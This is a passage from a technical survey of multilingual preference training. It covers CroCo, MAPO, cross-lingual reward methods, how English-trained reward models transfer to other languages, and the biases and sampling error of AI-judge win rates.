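In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) took both answers in each pair from the model being trained. They started with 20,000 English prompts from the instruction data of OLMo 3, an open language model, and used a translation model to put them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The model being trained then wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, or 1.28 million answers per language. They did this with two models, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller Tiny Aya.

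One reward model scored all the answers. It had learned its preferences from English data only, but it was built on Qwen3 8B, a multilingual model. For each prompt x, CroCo takes the mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x of the 64 scores R(x, y) and selects

$$y_w = \arg\max_y R(x,y), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_y \big|R(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\big|$$

The chosen answer has the highest score, and the rejected answer has the score closest to two standard deviations below the mean.

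Suppose the answers to a Danish prompt have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The best answer, which scores 7.1, becomes the chosen one. The target score for the rejected answer is two standard deviations below the mean, or 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. If the three lowest scores are −2.6, −1.2 and −0.4, CroCo rejects the answer that scores −1.2, because it is closest to the target, rather than the lowest-scoring one.

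### Why the lowest score is a poor choice

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed this rule in English in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, after noticing that the usual method, which pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, gave worse results as they sampled more answers. They tested this on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2, using a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for AI judges' bias toward longer answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 45.2% when trained on pairs from five samples per prompt, but 42.0% with 400.

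The team then varied the rejected answer, always using the best of 400 as the chosen one.

| Score of the rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of all | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| Two above | 28.4% |

Training on even the worst of these pairings improved on the model's original score of 23.8%. Pairs with a high-scoring rejected answer did poorly, probably because the two answers were too alike. Using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting.

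They argue that extreme scores in a large sample are outliers, and that the model learns little in DPO from a pair with a very wide gap in scores. The argument is loose, because DPO doesn't use the reward model's scores, only which answer is chosen. A simpler explanation, noted earlier for best-and-worst pairs, is that the worst of 400 answers is often too broken to be useful.

Avoiding the extreme seems to matter more than the exact distance, since any rejected answer between the mean and two standard deviations below it gave 48% or 49%. When samples are few, Xiao and colleagues reject the lowest-scoring of five answers, which is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean if scores are normally distributed.

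With 64 samples, CroCo would often reject the lowest or second-lowest answer even without the rule, because only one or two of the scores would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean under a normal distribution. The rule matters more for prompts where a few answers score far below the rest. Its contribution outside English is unclear because Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with training on pairs of highest and lowest answers.

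Training on the pairs as a whole had a modest effect on scores in EuroEval, a collection of tests in European languages. Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM on each of the seven languages separately and on all of them jointly, giving 14 results. Ten were better than the original model's, and none was more than 1.3 points worse. Tiny Aya's averages changed by at most 0.6 points.

The gains were clearer on open-ended prompts. When one AI judge compared the jointly trained models with the originals, their length-controlled win rates were 53.8% to 58.4% for EuroLLM and 55.5% to 66.3% for Tiny Aya, depending on the language. The gains were smaller with a second judge, which is less accurate on a multilingual test of AI judges and rated the original Tiny Aya better in English and Danish. Later sections compare CroCo with SFT and cover its results in smaller languages such as Irish and Maltese.

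### Prompt language and answers from another model

In the joint training set, the two answers in a pair can be in different languages. The prompt can be in the same language as the chosen answer, the rejected one or neither. Zhang and colleagues tried three arrangements with EuroLLM. In a separate test, they trained EuroLLM on answers that Tiny Aya generated, which makes the data off-policy. The table gives the change in EuroLLM's EuroEval average.

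| Language | Prompt matches chosen | Prompt language random | Prompt matches rejected | Tiny Aya's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.7 |

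In six of the seven languages, results were best when the prompt was in the same language as the chosen answer. This makes sense, because a Danish prompt with a French chosen answer and a Danish rejected one teaches the model to answer Danish prompts in French. Italian showed the opposite pattern, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of Italian tests and the high variance within them. If chance can produce a difference of 8.6 points in Italian, differences of about a point in the other languages are weak evidence.

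The same caution applies to the test of whether translating the prompts is worthwhile. Training on pairs in each target language raised EuroLLM's scores by an average of 0.85 points across the six non-English languages, compared with 0.4 for training on English pairs alone. Without Italian, the average gains are 0.3 points with target-language pairs and 0.6 with English pairs.

Training EuroLLM on pairs made from Tiny Aya's answers produced an average gain of 0.2 points over seven languages, compared with 0.4 points for pairs made from its own answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on whether the trained model wrote the answers, not on how good they are. Their experiment can't separate the two, because Tiny Aya is about a third of EuroLLM's size and its answers got lower scores from the reward model. The team also sampled Tiny Aya at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7.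 A lower temperature makes sampling less random, so its 64 answers to each prompt were probably more alike and offered less contrast.

A fairer test would use another model as strong as EuroLLM, at the same temperature. Geng and colleagues found that off-policy pairs from weaker models can work well, at least in English. On-policy answers also go out of date as training changes the model. Online DPO, covered in a later section, is meant to solve this problem.

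### MAPO: agreement with the English solution

CroCo needs a reward model, but some methods do without one by exploiting the fact that most models perform better in English than in other languages.

*MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) makes preference pairs from a model's own answers to mathematical word problems. The model solves a problem once in English and several times in another language, such as Chinese. A translation model then calculates how probable the English solution is as a translation of each Chinese one. In each pair of Chinese solutions, the one that gives the English solution the higher probability becomes the chosen answer.

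In one of their examples, 182 students suggest mashed potatoes for a menu, and 166 more students than that suggest bacon. The English solution adds the numbers and gets 348, while a Chinese solution subtracts them and gets 16. The English solution is an unlikely translation of the Chinese one, so a Chinese solution with the correct sum would receive a better score.

The team built its pairs from about 1,700 problems, translated into nine languages including Bengali, Swahili and French. They ran three rounds of DPO, sampling new solutions for each round. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over these nine languages and English. Both models had already been fine-tuned on translated mathematics. MGSM resembles the data used for that fine-tuning, while MSVAMP contains problems from a source not used in training.

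| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathOctopus 7B | MSVAMP | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| MathOctopus 7B | MGSM | 39.5 | 41.6 |
| MistralMathOctopus 7B | MSVAMP | 59.0 | 74.6 |
| MistralMathOctopus 7B | MGSM | 58.0 | 67.3 |

On MSVAMP, MathOctopus rose from 27.7% to 48.8% in Bengali and from 39.4% to 56.0% in Swahili. It also improved in English, although the pairs contained no English answers. On MGSM, however, its English score fell from 52.0% to 45.6%. Two other translation models gave similar results in a one-round test, so the method doesn't depend on a particular translator.

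MAPO suits mathematics because correct solutions tend to follow the same steps in any language. It would work poorly for letters or stories, where two good answers need not resemble each other.

### Preferring the translated English answer

*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to general instructions and drops the scoring. A model answers the same prompt in English and, for example, German, then translates each answer into the other language, which gives a pair of answers in each language. In both pairs, the answer first written in English is chosen and the one first written in German is rejected. The team trains the model on these pairs with DPO plus an SFT loss on the chosen answers, and the improved model generates the pairs for the next round.

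The German pairs are the reverse of those that Dang and colleagues built, in which translated answers were usually the rejected ones. They differ because Yang and colleagues began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which often replied in the wrong language when the prompt wasn't in English. GPT-4 gave the model's Russian answers an average of 2.2 out of 10 and Russian translations of its English answers 7.8, so even a stilted translation was an improvement. As the model's German or Russian improves, though, these pairs increasingly teach it to prefer translated wording.

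The labels also become less reliable where the model is already competent. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 100 pairs per language and agreed with the label in the following share of cases.

| Language | Agreement | Language | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 79% | German | 70% |
| Russian | 74% | French | 60% |
| English | 72% | Spanish, Italian | 57% |

Two rounds of training with 1,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French raised the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 14.7% to 22.2%. The win rate in Russian rose from 7.8% to 19.3%, but in Spanish it rose only from 18.1% to 21.2%. The English win rate rose from 24.9% to 34.1%, even though the chosen English answers were the model's own and only the rejected ones were new. This improvement fits the delta learning hypothesis.

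Part of the Russian gain must have come from learning to reply in Russian. But Qwen2 7B, which rarely replies in the wrong language, also improved, from 16.0% to 21.9% on average.

The method needs a model that can translate into the target language. In a separate run with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama's win rate in Swahili rose only from 1.0% to 2.1%, and in Bengali from 1.1% to 4.5%. Using Google's translations instead of the model's own raised the final win rates to 3.5% and 6.0%.

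### Implicit cross-lingual rewarding

The same group later used English preferences without relying on a particular English answer. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) start with a Llama 3 8B model trained with SFT and then DPO on English pairs. DPO gives this model an implicit reward, which implicit cross-lingual rewarding (ICR) uses to score answers in other languages.

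For a Russian prompt, the model writes ten answers in Russian. ICR then scores each one as a reply to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Russian:

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha |y|$$

Here x_en is the English prompt with the added instruction, |y| is the answer's length, and α sets the penalty for long answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. The lowest-scoring answer of ten is much less extreme than the lowest of 400. After training, the new model writes and scores the answers for the next round, while the original SFT model remains the reference for scoring.

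The team compared this score with three alternatives, using GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language as the standard. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with GPT-4o.

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICR: English prompt, original answer | 71 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Implicit reward, prompt in the answer's language | 71 | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
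| Implicit reward, answer translated into English | 71 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Separate reward model trained on chat preferences | 65 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

With so few pairs, the small lead over the separate reward model could be due to chance. Translating the answers into English gave labels no more accurate than random guessing. Okapi also ranked English translations, but it used ChatGPT to translate them instead of the 8-billion-parameter model used here.

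Two rounds with 3,000 prompts raised the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 13.7% to 26.4% across English and the four other languages. The answers also became a third longer, so the length-controlled win rate, which rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, is the fairer measure. The group's earlier method reached 13.9% from the same starting model. In a run with lower-resource languages, ICR raised the win rate without length control from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

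Zhang and colleagues report that an ICR model and a MAPO model both score below the original EuroLLM-9B on EuroEval in the four languages they compared. This is weak evidence about the methods because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the preference pairs from that of the base model. The ICR model is built on Llama 3 8B, and the MAPO model, which is specialized for mathematics, is built on the older Llama 2 13B.

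### When the English answer is wrong or out of place

She et al. describe no check that the English solution is correct. Before training, MathOctopus 7B solved only 47% of English test problems of the kind used to build the pairs, so about half of its reference solutions may have been wrong. MAPO improved the model anyway. One likely reason is that when the English solution is wrong, the attempts in other languages are often wrong too, and choosing between two wrong solutions does limited harm. A pair is damaging when it ranks a correct Chinese solution below one that repeats the English mistake.

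In their own mathematics experiment, Yang and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved correctly in English. Average accuracy on MGSM across their five training languages rose from 51.5% to 63.2%, compared with 61.3% for MAPO with the same amount of data. About two thirds of this 1.9-point lead came from German alone. The filter requires known answers, which MAPO does not need, so the lead may be due as much to cleaner references as to how the pairs were chosen.

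Most everyday requests have no answer key. For these, the method always treats the English answer as better, even in Spanish, where GPT-4 disagreed with 43% of the labels. CM-Align tries to fix this by selecting English answers that are consistent with one another, which can remove some errors but not those the model makes consistently.

A good English answer can also be wrong for someone who asks in another language. Suppose a German asks for a traditional Christmas Eve dinner. The model suggests roast turkey when it answers in English, but potato salad with sausages, a common choice in Germany, when it answers in German. Preferring the translated English answer would teach the model to recommend turkey. ICR and CroCo compare answers written in German, so they could choose the potato salad, but both would judge it using preferences learned from English data.

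Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work. The benchmarks used to evaluate MAPO, ICR and the translated-answer method consist of questions translated from English, so they would rarely reveal a loss of cultural alignment.

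## How reward models and AI judges score answers in different languages

Reward models labelled most of the pairs described so far, and AI judges measured most of the gains. An AI judge is a language model, usually a large one, instructed to compare two answers. Reward models and AI judges both have to tell better answers from worse ones in languages such as Turkish, although most preference data is in English. If they share a bias, for example towards long answers, training strengthens that bias and raises evaluation scores as a result.

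### From English preferences to other languages

A reward model usually starts as a multilingual language model, which already represents an English sentence and its Spanish translation in related ways. Preference training in English then teaches it which qualities make an answer good. If the model represents those qualities similarly across languages, it can rank Spanish answers without training on any Spanish comparisons.

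Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested this with human ratings of summaries in English, German, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained one reward model per language and used each to improve summaries in the other five. They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They repeated the best-of-n experiment with dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian.

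In the best cases, people preferred the improved model to the original SFT model more than 70% of the time. For summaries, Google's PaLM 2-L judged all 30 pairs of different languages, and the average win rate with best-of-n was 58.8%. Translating the ratings into the target language and training a new reward model on them gave a win rate of 57.5%. Translation therefore brought no benefit, and it requires a separate reward model for every language.

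A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models learn accidental cues, such as words that happened to be common in highly rated Turkish summaries. Unlike a model writing Turkish, a model writing German can't raise its score by using those words. The evidence for this is slight, because word counts alone explained only a little more of the variation in scores when a reward model rated its own language (65%) than when it rated another (63%).

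English was most often the best source language, but the team found no reliable way to predict which pairs of languages would work well. Neither the amount of data nor grammatical similarity explained the results. All six languages have fairly plentiful data, so the study doesn't show whether the method works for Swahili or Wolof.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared English preferences with translated ones more directly. They collected 86,000 English pairs and machine-translated them into four languages. They trained reward models on each version, starting from two multilingual models with 3 billion parameters, and tested them on translations of RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model chose the right answer.

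| Test language | Llama 3.2, translated pairs | Llama 3.2, English pairs | Qwen2.5, translated pairs | Qwen2.5, English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

Reward models trained on English preferences did better in all eight comparisons. But the other reward models were trained on machine translations, so the result doesn't show that English preferences are better than preferences collected from Korean or Chinese speakers.

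The averages also don't show how poorly the English-trained models did on ordinary chat in Chinese. They scored only 54.7% and 58.7%, where guessing would give 50%, and were 14 and 11 points worse than the models trained on Chinese translations. On Chinese reasoning, which includes programming and mathematics, they gained 17 to 27 points.

Hong and colleagues think English training works well because it disturbs the base model least. To measure this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and stacked the five internal representations into a matrix. They then calculated

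$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_5}$$

where the σ values are the matrix's singular values, largest first. These measure how much of the matrix lies along each of five independent directions. If f is close to 1, the representations have nearly collapsed onto a single direction, and the model has lost much of what distinguished the languages. English-trained reward models stayed closest to the base model, while Korean-trained ones moved furthest towards collapse. This is a correlation across a few models, and damage from translation could explain both the collapse and the lower accuracy.

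The team also used the reward models to label training data. They had Qwen2.5 7B write four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, then trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Labels from the English-trained reward model raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in all four languages, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish. These labels worked at least as well as those from the target-language reward models, and tied with them in Chinese.

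### Accuracy on M-RewardBench

Gureja and colleagues evaluated 25 reward models of three kinds in 23 languages on M-RewardBench, the translated test set described earlier. Classifiers output a score for each answer. Generative reward models are ordinary language models that choose the better answer when asked, as AI judges do. Implicit reward models are DPO-trained models that score answers with their implicit rewards.

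The table gives results for one reward model of each kind in nine of the languages, and the class Joshi and colleagues assigned to each language based on how much data is available for it.

| Language | Class | GPT-4 Turbo (generative) | URM Llama 3.1 8B (classifier) | Tülu 2 13B DPO (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 72.1 |
| French | 5 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 72.2 |
| Arabic | 5 | 83.7 | 76.7 | 63.7 |
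| Portuguese | 4 | 83.9 | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| Hindi | 4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 59.4 |
| Persian | 4 | 81.9 | 74.2 | 57.5 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 83.9 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Greek | 3 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 63.5 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 82.4 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| Average, 23 languages | | 83.5 | 76.2 | 68.1 |

Gureja and colleagues report that reward models do better in high-resource languages. The effect is modest across the 23 languages in their benchmark. From resource class 5 (the highest) to class 3, the average falls from 84.1% to 83.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, from 77.8% to 73.0% for URM and from 69.4% to 67.4% for Tülu. Script seems to matter at least as much for Tülu, which does well in Indonesian but poorly in Arabic, Persian and Hindi. None of the languages belongs to the bottom three classes, so the benchmark doesn't test reward models in truly low-resource languages.

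Generative reward models scored about 3% lower on average in other languages than in English, while the other two kinds scored more than 8% lower. Many of the generative models are much larger, but size doesn't fully explain the gap. Gemma 2 9B, a generative model, scored between 74.3% and 77.8% in every language, while the similarly sized URM ranged from 64.0% to 79.8%.

Very small generative models are poor judges even in English. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) asked models to label three English preference datasets. Qwen 3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B scored between 48% and 50%, no better than guessing. Qwen 3 14B reached 90% and 71% on two of the datasets but stayed at chance on the third, where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time.

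Accuracy also depends on the task. The ten best reward models on M-RewardBench scored an average of about six points lower in other languages than in English on chat and safety, but only about two points lower on reasoning. URM and Tülu each lost more than 20 points on the easier of the two chat sets. A model with a good overall score can therefore still judge everyday answers poorly, as happened in Hong and colleagues' Chinese test.

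Reward models also sometimes changed their choices when the same pair of answers appeared in another language. Gureja and colleagues measured agreement across languages with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when all choices match. No reward model scored 1. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but less consistent across languages.

By 2026, the gap between classifiers and large generative models had closed. Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the English-trained reward model used in CroCo, averaged 88.2% accuracy over the 23 languages, 4.7 points above GPT-4 Turbo's earlier result. It scored 90% to 91% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies an average of about 87% in the other 17.

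Scores are comparable only on the same version of the test. GPT-4o scored 79.8% in Chinese on M-RewardBench but 72.1% on the Chinese RewardBench that Hong and colleagues prepared. The wording of the translations, the filtering of bad examples and the instructions to the model could all contribute to the difference.

Accuracy is also much lower when two answers are close in quality. M-RewardBench includes a separate set of translations into and out of German and Chinese, with scores from human translators. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the best and worst of five German translations of an English text, it picked the better one 95% of the time, but this fell to 66% when the two translations had similar human scores. A reward model can therefore be reliable for pairs with a wide quality gap and still do badly at ranking 64 similar answers.

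### When ranking within a language is enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model can be useful in many languages even if its scores aren't comparable between them. DPO needs only the correct order of two answers to the same prompt.

A simple model of the problem shows what this argument covers. Suppose r is an ideal quality score, but in language ℓ the reward model outputs

$$s = a_\ell\, r + b_\ell, \qquad a_\ell > 0$$

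The number b shifts all scores in the language up or down, and a stretches or compresses them. The answer with the highest s still has the highest r. CroCo's choice of the rejected answer doesn't change either, because the mean and standard deviation shift and stretch along with the scores:

$$\big|s - (\mu_s - 2\sigma_s)\big| = a_\ell\,\big|r - (\mu_r - 2\sigma_r)\big|$$

If the reward model scored every Danish answer five points too low and halved the gaps between them, CroCo would build the same Danish pairs.

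The argument is sound for distortions that preserve the order of the answers, but it does not establish that the order is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this directly for each language. They report that average scores in their seven languages differ by at most 0.9 points, while scores within a language have a standard deviation of about 6. But a reward model that assigned scores at random could produce the same pattern. They also print answers from different parts of the score range to show that the ranking makes sense, but all the examples are in English.

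The 88.2% score on M-RewardBench is better evidence, but the benchmark doesn't cover Danish, one of CroCo's seven main languages, or Irish, Maltese, Welsh and Galician, for which the team also trained models.

The damage from ranking errors depends on whether they are random. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so a reversed pair cancels a correct one. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the net signal is 1 − 2e times what perfect labels would give. At the Skywork model's 11.8% error rate, about 76% of the signal would remain. At the 54.7% accuracy that Hong and colleagues found in Chinese chat, only 9% would remain.

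Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they don't cancel out. If a reward model consistently gives higher scores to Danish answers with English phrasing, DPO will teach the language model to write that way. The wide score gap between CroCo's chosen and rejected answers doesn't protect against this, since the bias may have created the gap.

### When scores must be comparable

Preference pairs that mix languages require scores that are comparable across languages. In CroCo's joint training set, a Danish answer can be paired with a French one, so a reward model that scores all French answers slightly too high will affect which answer wins.

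Even a small bias toward one language can affect which answer scores highest in a large pool. Suppose seven languages contribute 64 answers each, all with the same normal distribution of quality, and the reward model adds 0.9 points to the French scores. If the standard deviation is 6, the shift is only 0.15 standard deviations, but a French answer would score highest about one and a half times as often as an answer in any one of the other languages. The effect would be larger if scores for a single prompt had a smaller standard deviation.

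Zhang and colleagues checked that each language appears about equally often among the chosen and rejected answers. The check rules out a simple preference for English, but it doesn't show whether a particular French answer was better than a particular Danish one. A developer can avoid the problem by pairing only answers in the same language.

Online training raises a different problem because it uses the scores themselves. Dang and colleagues used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an online method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. They sampled two answers per prompt, so the update for one answer depends on its reward minus the other's. An error that makes all Hindi scores five points too high therefore cancels, but if the gaps between Hindi scores are twice as wide as they should be, the reward part of each update doubles.

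The KL penalty doesn't grow with the rewards, so doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best possible model as halving β, the penalty's weight. If rewards are on a larger scale in Hindi than in Spanish, the model may drift further from its starting point in Hindi, even though the developer chose a single β for both. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation in each language would correct the scale but not a wrong ranking, and online training can drive the model towards answers the reward model overrates.

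Fixed score cut-offs cause similar problems. A rule that keeps only answers scoring above 3 might discard good answers in one language and keep bad ones in another.

### How a win-rate test works

Researchers usually test preference training by having an AI judge compare the trained model's answers with another model's. Dang and colleagues used 200 prompts in each language and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They randomized the order of the two answers because judges can favour a position. They told the judge that a good answer should be in the right language, address the request, and be comprehensible, grammatical and fluent. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a one-sentence comparison and then named a winner or declared a tie.

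Ties make the win rate easy to misread. The model that won 54.4% of comparisons with the original Aya 23 8B lost 35.8% and tied the rest. Another version won only 43.3% but lost 40.6%, so it was still slightly better than the original. The difference between wins and losses, 18.6 points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, is a clearer measure. Some studies count a tie as half a win, so 50% means the two models are equal.

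Wu and colleagues checked how often two AI judges agreed with people.

| Task and language | PaLM 2-L and a person | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, English | 65% | 69% | 63% |
| Summaries, Spanish | 66% | 62% | 67% |
| Dialogue, English | 69% | 59% | – |
| Dialogue, Spanish | 62% | 60% | – |

For the summaries, the AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so they are a reasonable substitute on average, at least in English and Spanish. But a typical verdict still has roughly a one-in-three chance of differing from a given person's. Over many prompts, random disagreements reduce the measured difference between two models, while shared biases can create a difference that people wouldn't see.

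### Longer answers and translated prompts

The best-known bias is towards longer answers. Alongside their summarisation results, Dang and colleagues report average lengths of 138 tokens for the original model, 234 after DPO (70% longer) and 171 after RLOO (24% longer). They consider the RLOO model's answers close enough in length to the original's that the judge's bias is unlikely to explain the RLOO model's large gains.

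This is plausible, although 24% is not negligible. The lengths support the finding that RLOO beat DPO, because a bias towards longer answers would have favoured DPO, but DPO's gain over the original model is harder to trust.

Reward models can have the same bias. Wu and colleagues compared their dialogue reward models with a rule based only on length. The models and the rule agreed on 72.6% of pairs, whereas two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would be expected to agree on 56.6%.

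A length-controlled win rate reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward longer answers. It uses a regression to estimate how the difference in length affects the judge's verdicts, then predicts the win rate if both answers were equally long. This correction cut the final win rate for implicit cross-lingual rewarding by almost a third. It may also remove some real improvement, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete.

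Another concern is that most test prompts are translations. The 200 prompts that Dang and colleagues used come from Dolly, an English instruction set. The curators of the multilingual version avoided prompts with cultural or geographic references, and professional annotators corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish translations. For *Aya Expanse*, Dang, Singh and colleagues created m-ArenaHard by translating 500 harder English prompts with Google Translate.

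Using the same questions in every language makes the results easier to compare, but leaving out cultural references excludes much of what people in different countries ask about. The training prompts were also translations, so a model may have learned to handle translated wording in a way that helps less with questions people write themselves.

### Related judges and disagreement between judges

If the same model labels the training pairs and judges the result, a high win rate may show only that the trained model learned to match that judge's preferences. Dang and colleagues avoided this by labelling with Cohere's reward model and judging with GPT-4 Turbo. The two agreed 87.3% of the time across 23 languages when ranking answers from Command and Command R+, the models used to make the training pairs. Among the five languages with separate figures, agreement ranged from 84.4% in Turkish to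 91.0% in Portuguese.

The team presents this agreement as evidence that the reward model is good, but it also means the judge isn't a very independent check. Two judges will also agree often if one model's answers are usually better. In the training pairs, the reward model rejected the translated Command answer 91% of the time. If two judges each favoured Command R+ that often, they would agree on 84% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated.

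The choice of judge can change the result considerably. Dang, Singh and colleagues evaluated their model, Aya Expanse, with both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judges, and the results differed significantly. They concluded that GPT-4o-mini was biased towards Aya Expanse, so they used GPT-4o for the final figures.

Zhang and colleagues published results from two judges. The table shows the length-controlled win rates of CroCo-trained models against the original models, counting each tie as half a win.

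| Language | EuroLLM, Qwen3.6 judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | Tiny Aya, Qwen3.6 judge | Tiny Aya, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

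Magistral is a less accurate judge than Qwen3.6, scoring 78.9% on M-RewardBench compared with 90.8%. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. If a judge is right with probability p, the measured margin is 2p − 1 times the true one, or 58% of it for Magistral and 82% for Qwen3.6. Magistral's margins should therefore be about 71% as large as Qwen3.6's.

The EuroLLM results closely match what random mistakes would predict. The average margin above parity was 6.2 points with Qwen3.6 and 4.2 with Magistral, or 67% as large. For Tiny Aya, the margin fell from 11.0 points with Qwen3.6 to 1.8 with Magistral, a far larger drop than random mistakes would predict.

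The two judges must be scoring Tiny Aya's answers by different criteria. One possible reason is that Qwen3.6 comes from the same family as Qwen3 8B, the base of the reward model that labelled CroCo's pairs. Shared preferences would inflate the win rate, but they should have inflated EuroLLM's too. Ratings from native speakers could settle this, but the study had no human evaluation. EuroLLM's improvement is fairly convincing, but the size of Tiny Aya's is uncertain.

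A judge may also favour the preferences of people other than those the model is meant to serve. Galatolo and Beloucif examined the internal representations of models reading answers from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Preferred and rejected answers formed distinct groups in a model that had only been pretrained, but the separation was much weaker or absent after SFT and preference training. They take this as a sign that such models judge poorly for people whose preferences differ from those in the usual training data, although this analysis did not test the models' verdicts.

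### Sampling error

A test on 200 prompts is also imprecise. Count each win as +1, each loss as −1 and each tie as 0. The average is the difference between the win rate W and the loss rate L, and its standard error over n prompts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(W+L) - (W-L)^2}{n}}$$

If two equally good models tie on 10% of prompts, each wins 45% on average. With 200 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of √(0.9/200), or 6.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points in each direction, so a model that wins 50% of comparisons and loses 40% may be no better than its opponent.

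Many results for individual languages are within this range. In the run by Dang and colleagues with RLOO and 230,000 prompts, wins exceeded losses in all 23 languages, but the difference was large enough to exclude zero in only 13. The differences in French (+7), Greek (+8) and Russian (+9) were too small. In the corresponding DPO run, wins exceeded losses by enough to exclude zero in only eight languages. The Spanish result in that run, −10.5, could also be due to chance.

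Averages over many languages are more precise, but not by as much as the number of verdicts suggests. If the 23 results were independent, the standard error of their average would be 1.4 points. However, the prompts are translations of the same 200 questions, and a model that does well on a question in German will often do well on it in Dutch. Even a correlation of 0.2 between languages would raise the standard error to 3.2 points. An average lead of 16 points is still convincing, but a difference of two or three points between training recipes could be due to chance.

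Adding prompts reduces the error slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. Narrowing the interval for one language to ±5 points would take about 1,400 prompts. CroCo's test used 498 per language, and Zhang and colleagues report standard errors of up to 2.7 points for EuroLLM's win rates with the Qwen3.6 judge. With an error that large, the 58.4% win rate in Dutch is clearly above 50%, but the 53.8% in Danish is not.

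### Rubric scores instead of win rates

Even a precise win rate depends on the opponent. The RLOO model that Dang and colleagues trained beat Mistral 7B in 97% of Greek comparisons and 58% of French ones. Against the original Aya 23 8B, it won 50.5% in Greek and 49.5% in French, so the 97% mostly reflects how poorly Mistral writes Greek.

This makes win rates a bad way to find out whether a model serves all its languages equally well, a central aim of Tiny Aya. Salamanca and colleagues evaluated its open-ended answers with rubric scores instead. The judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, such as following the instruction and writing naturally, without seeing a competing answer. The score shows whether an answer is good, whereas a win may mean only that the other answer was worse. Adding new models also takes less judging, since ten models need only ten sets of scores but 45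 sets of comparisons if each is compared with every other.

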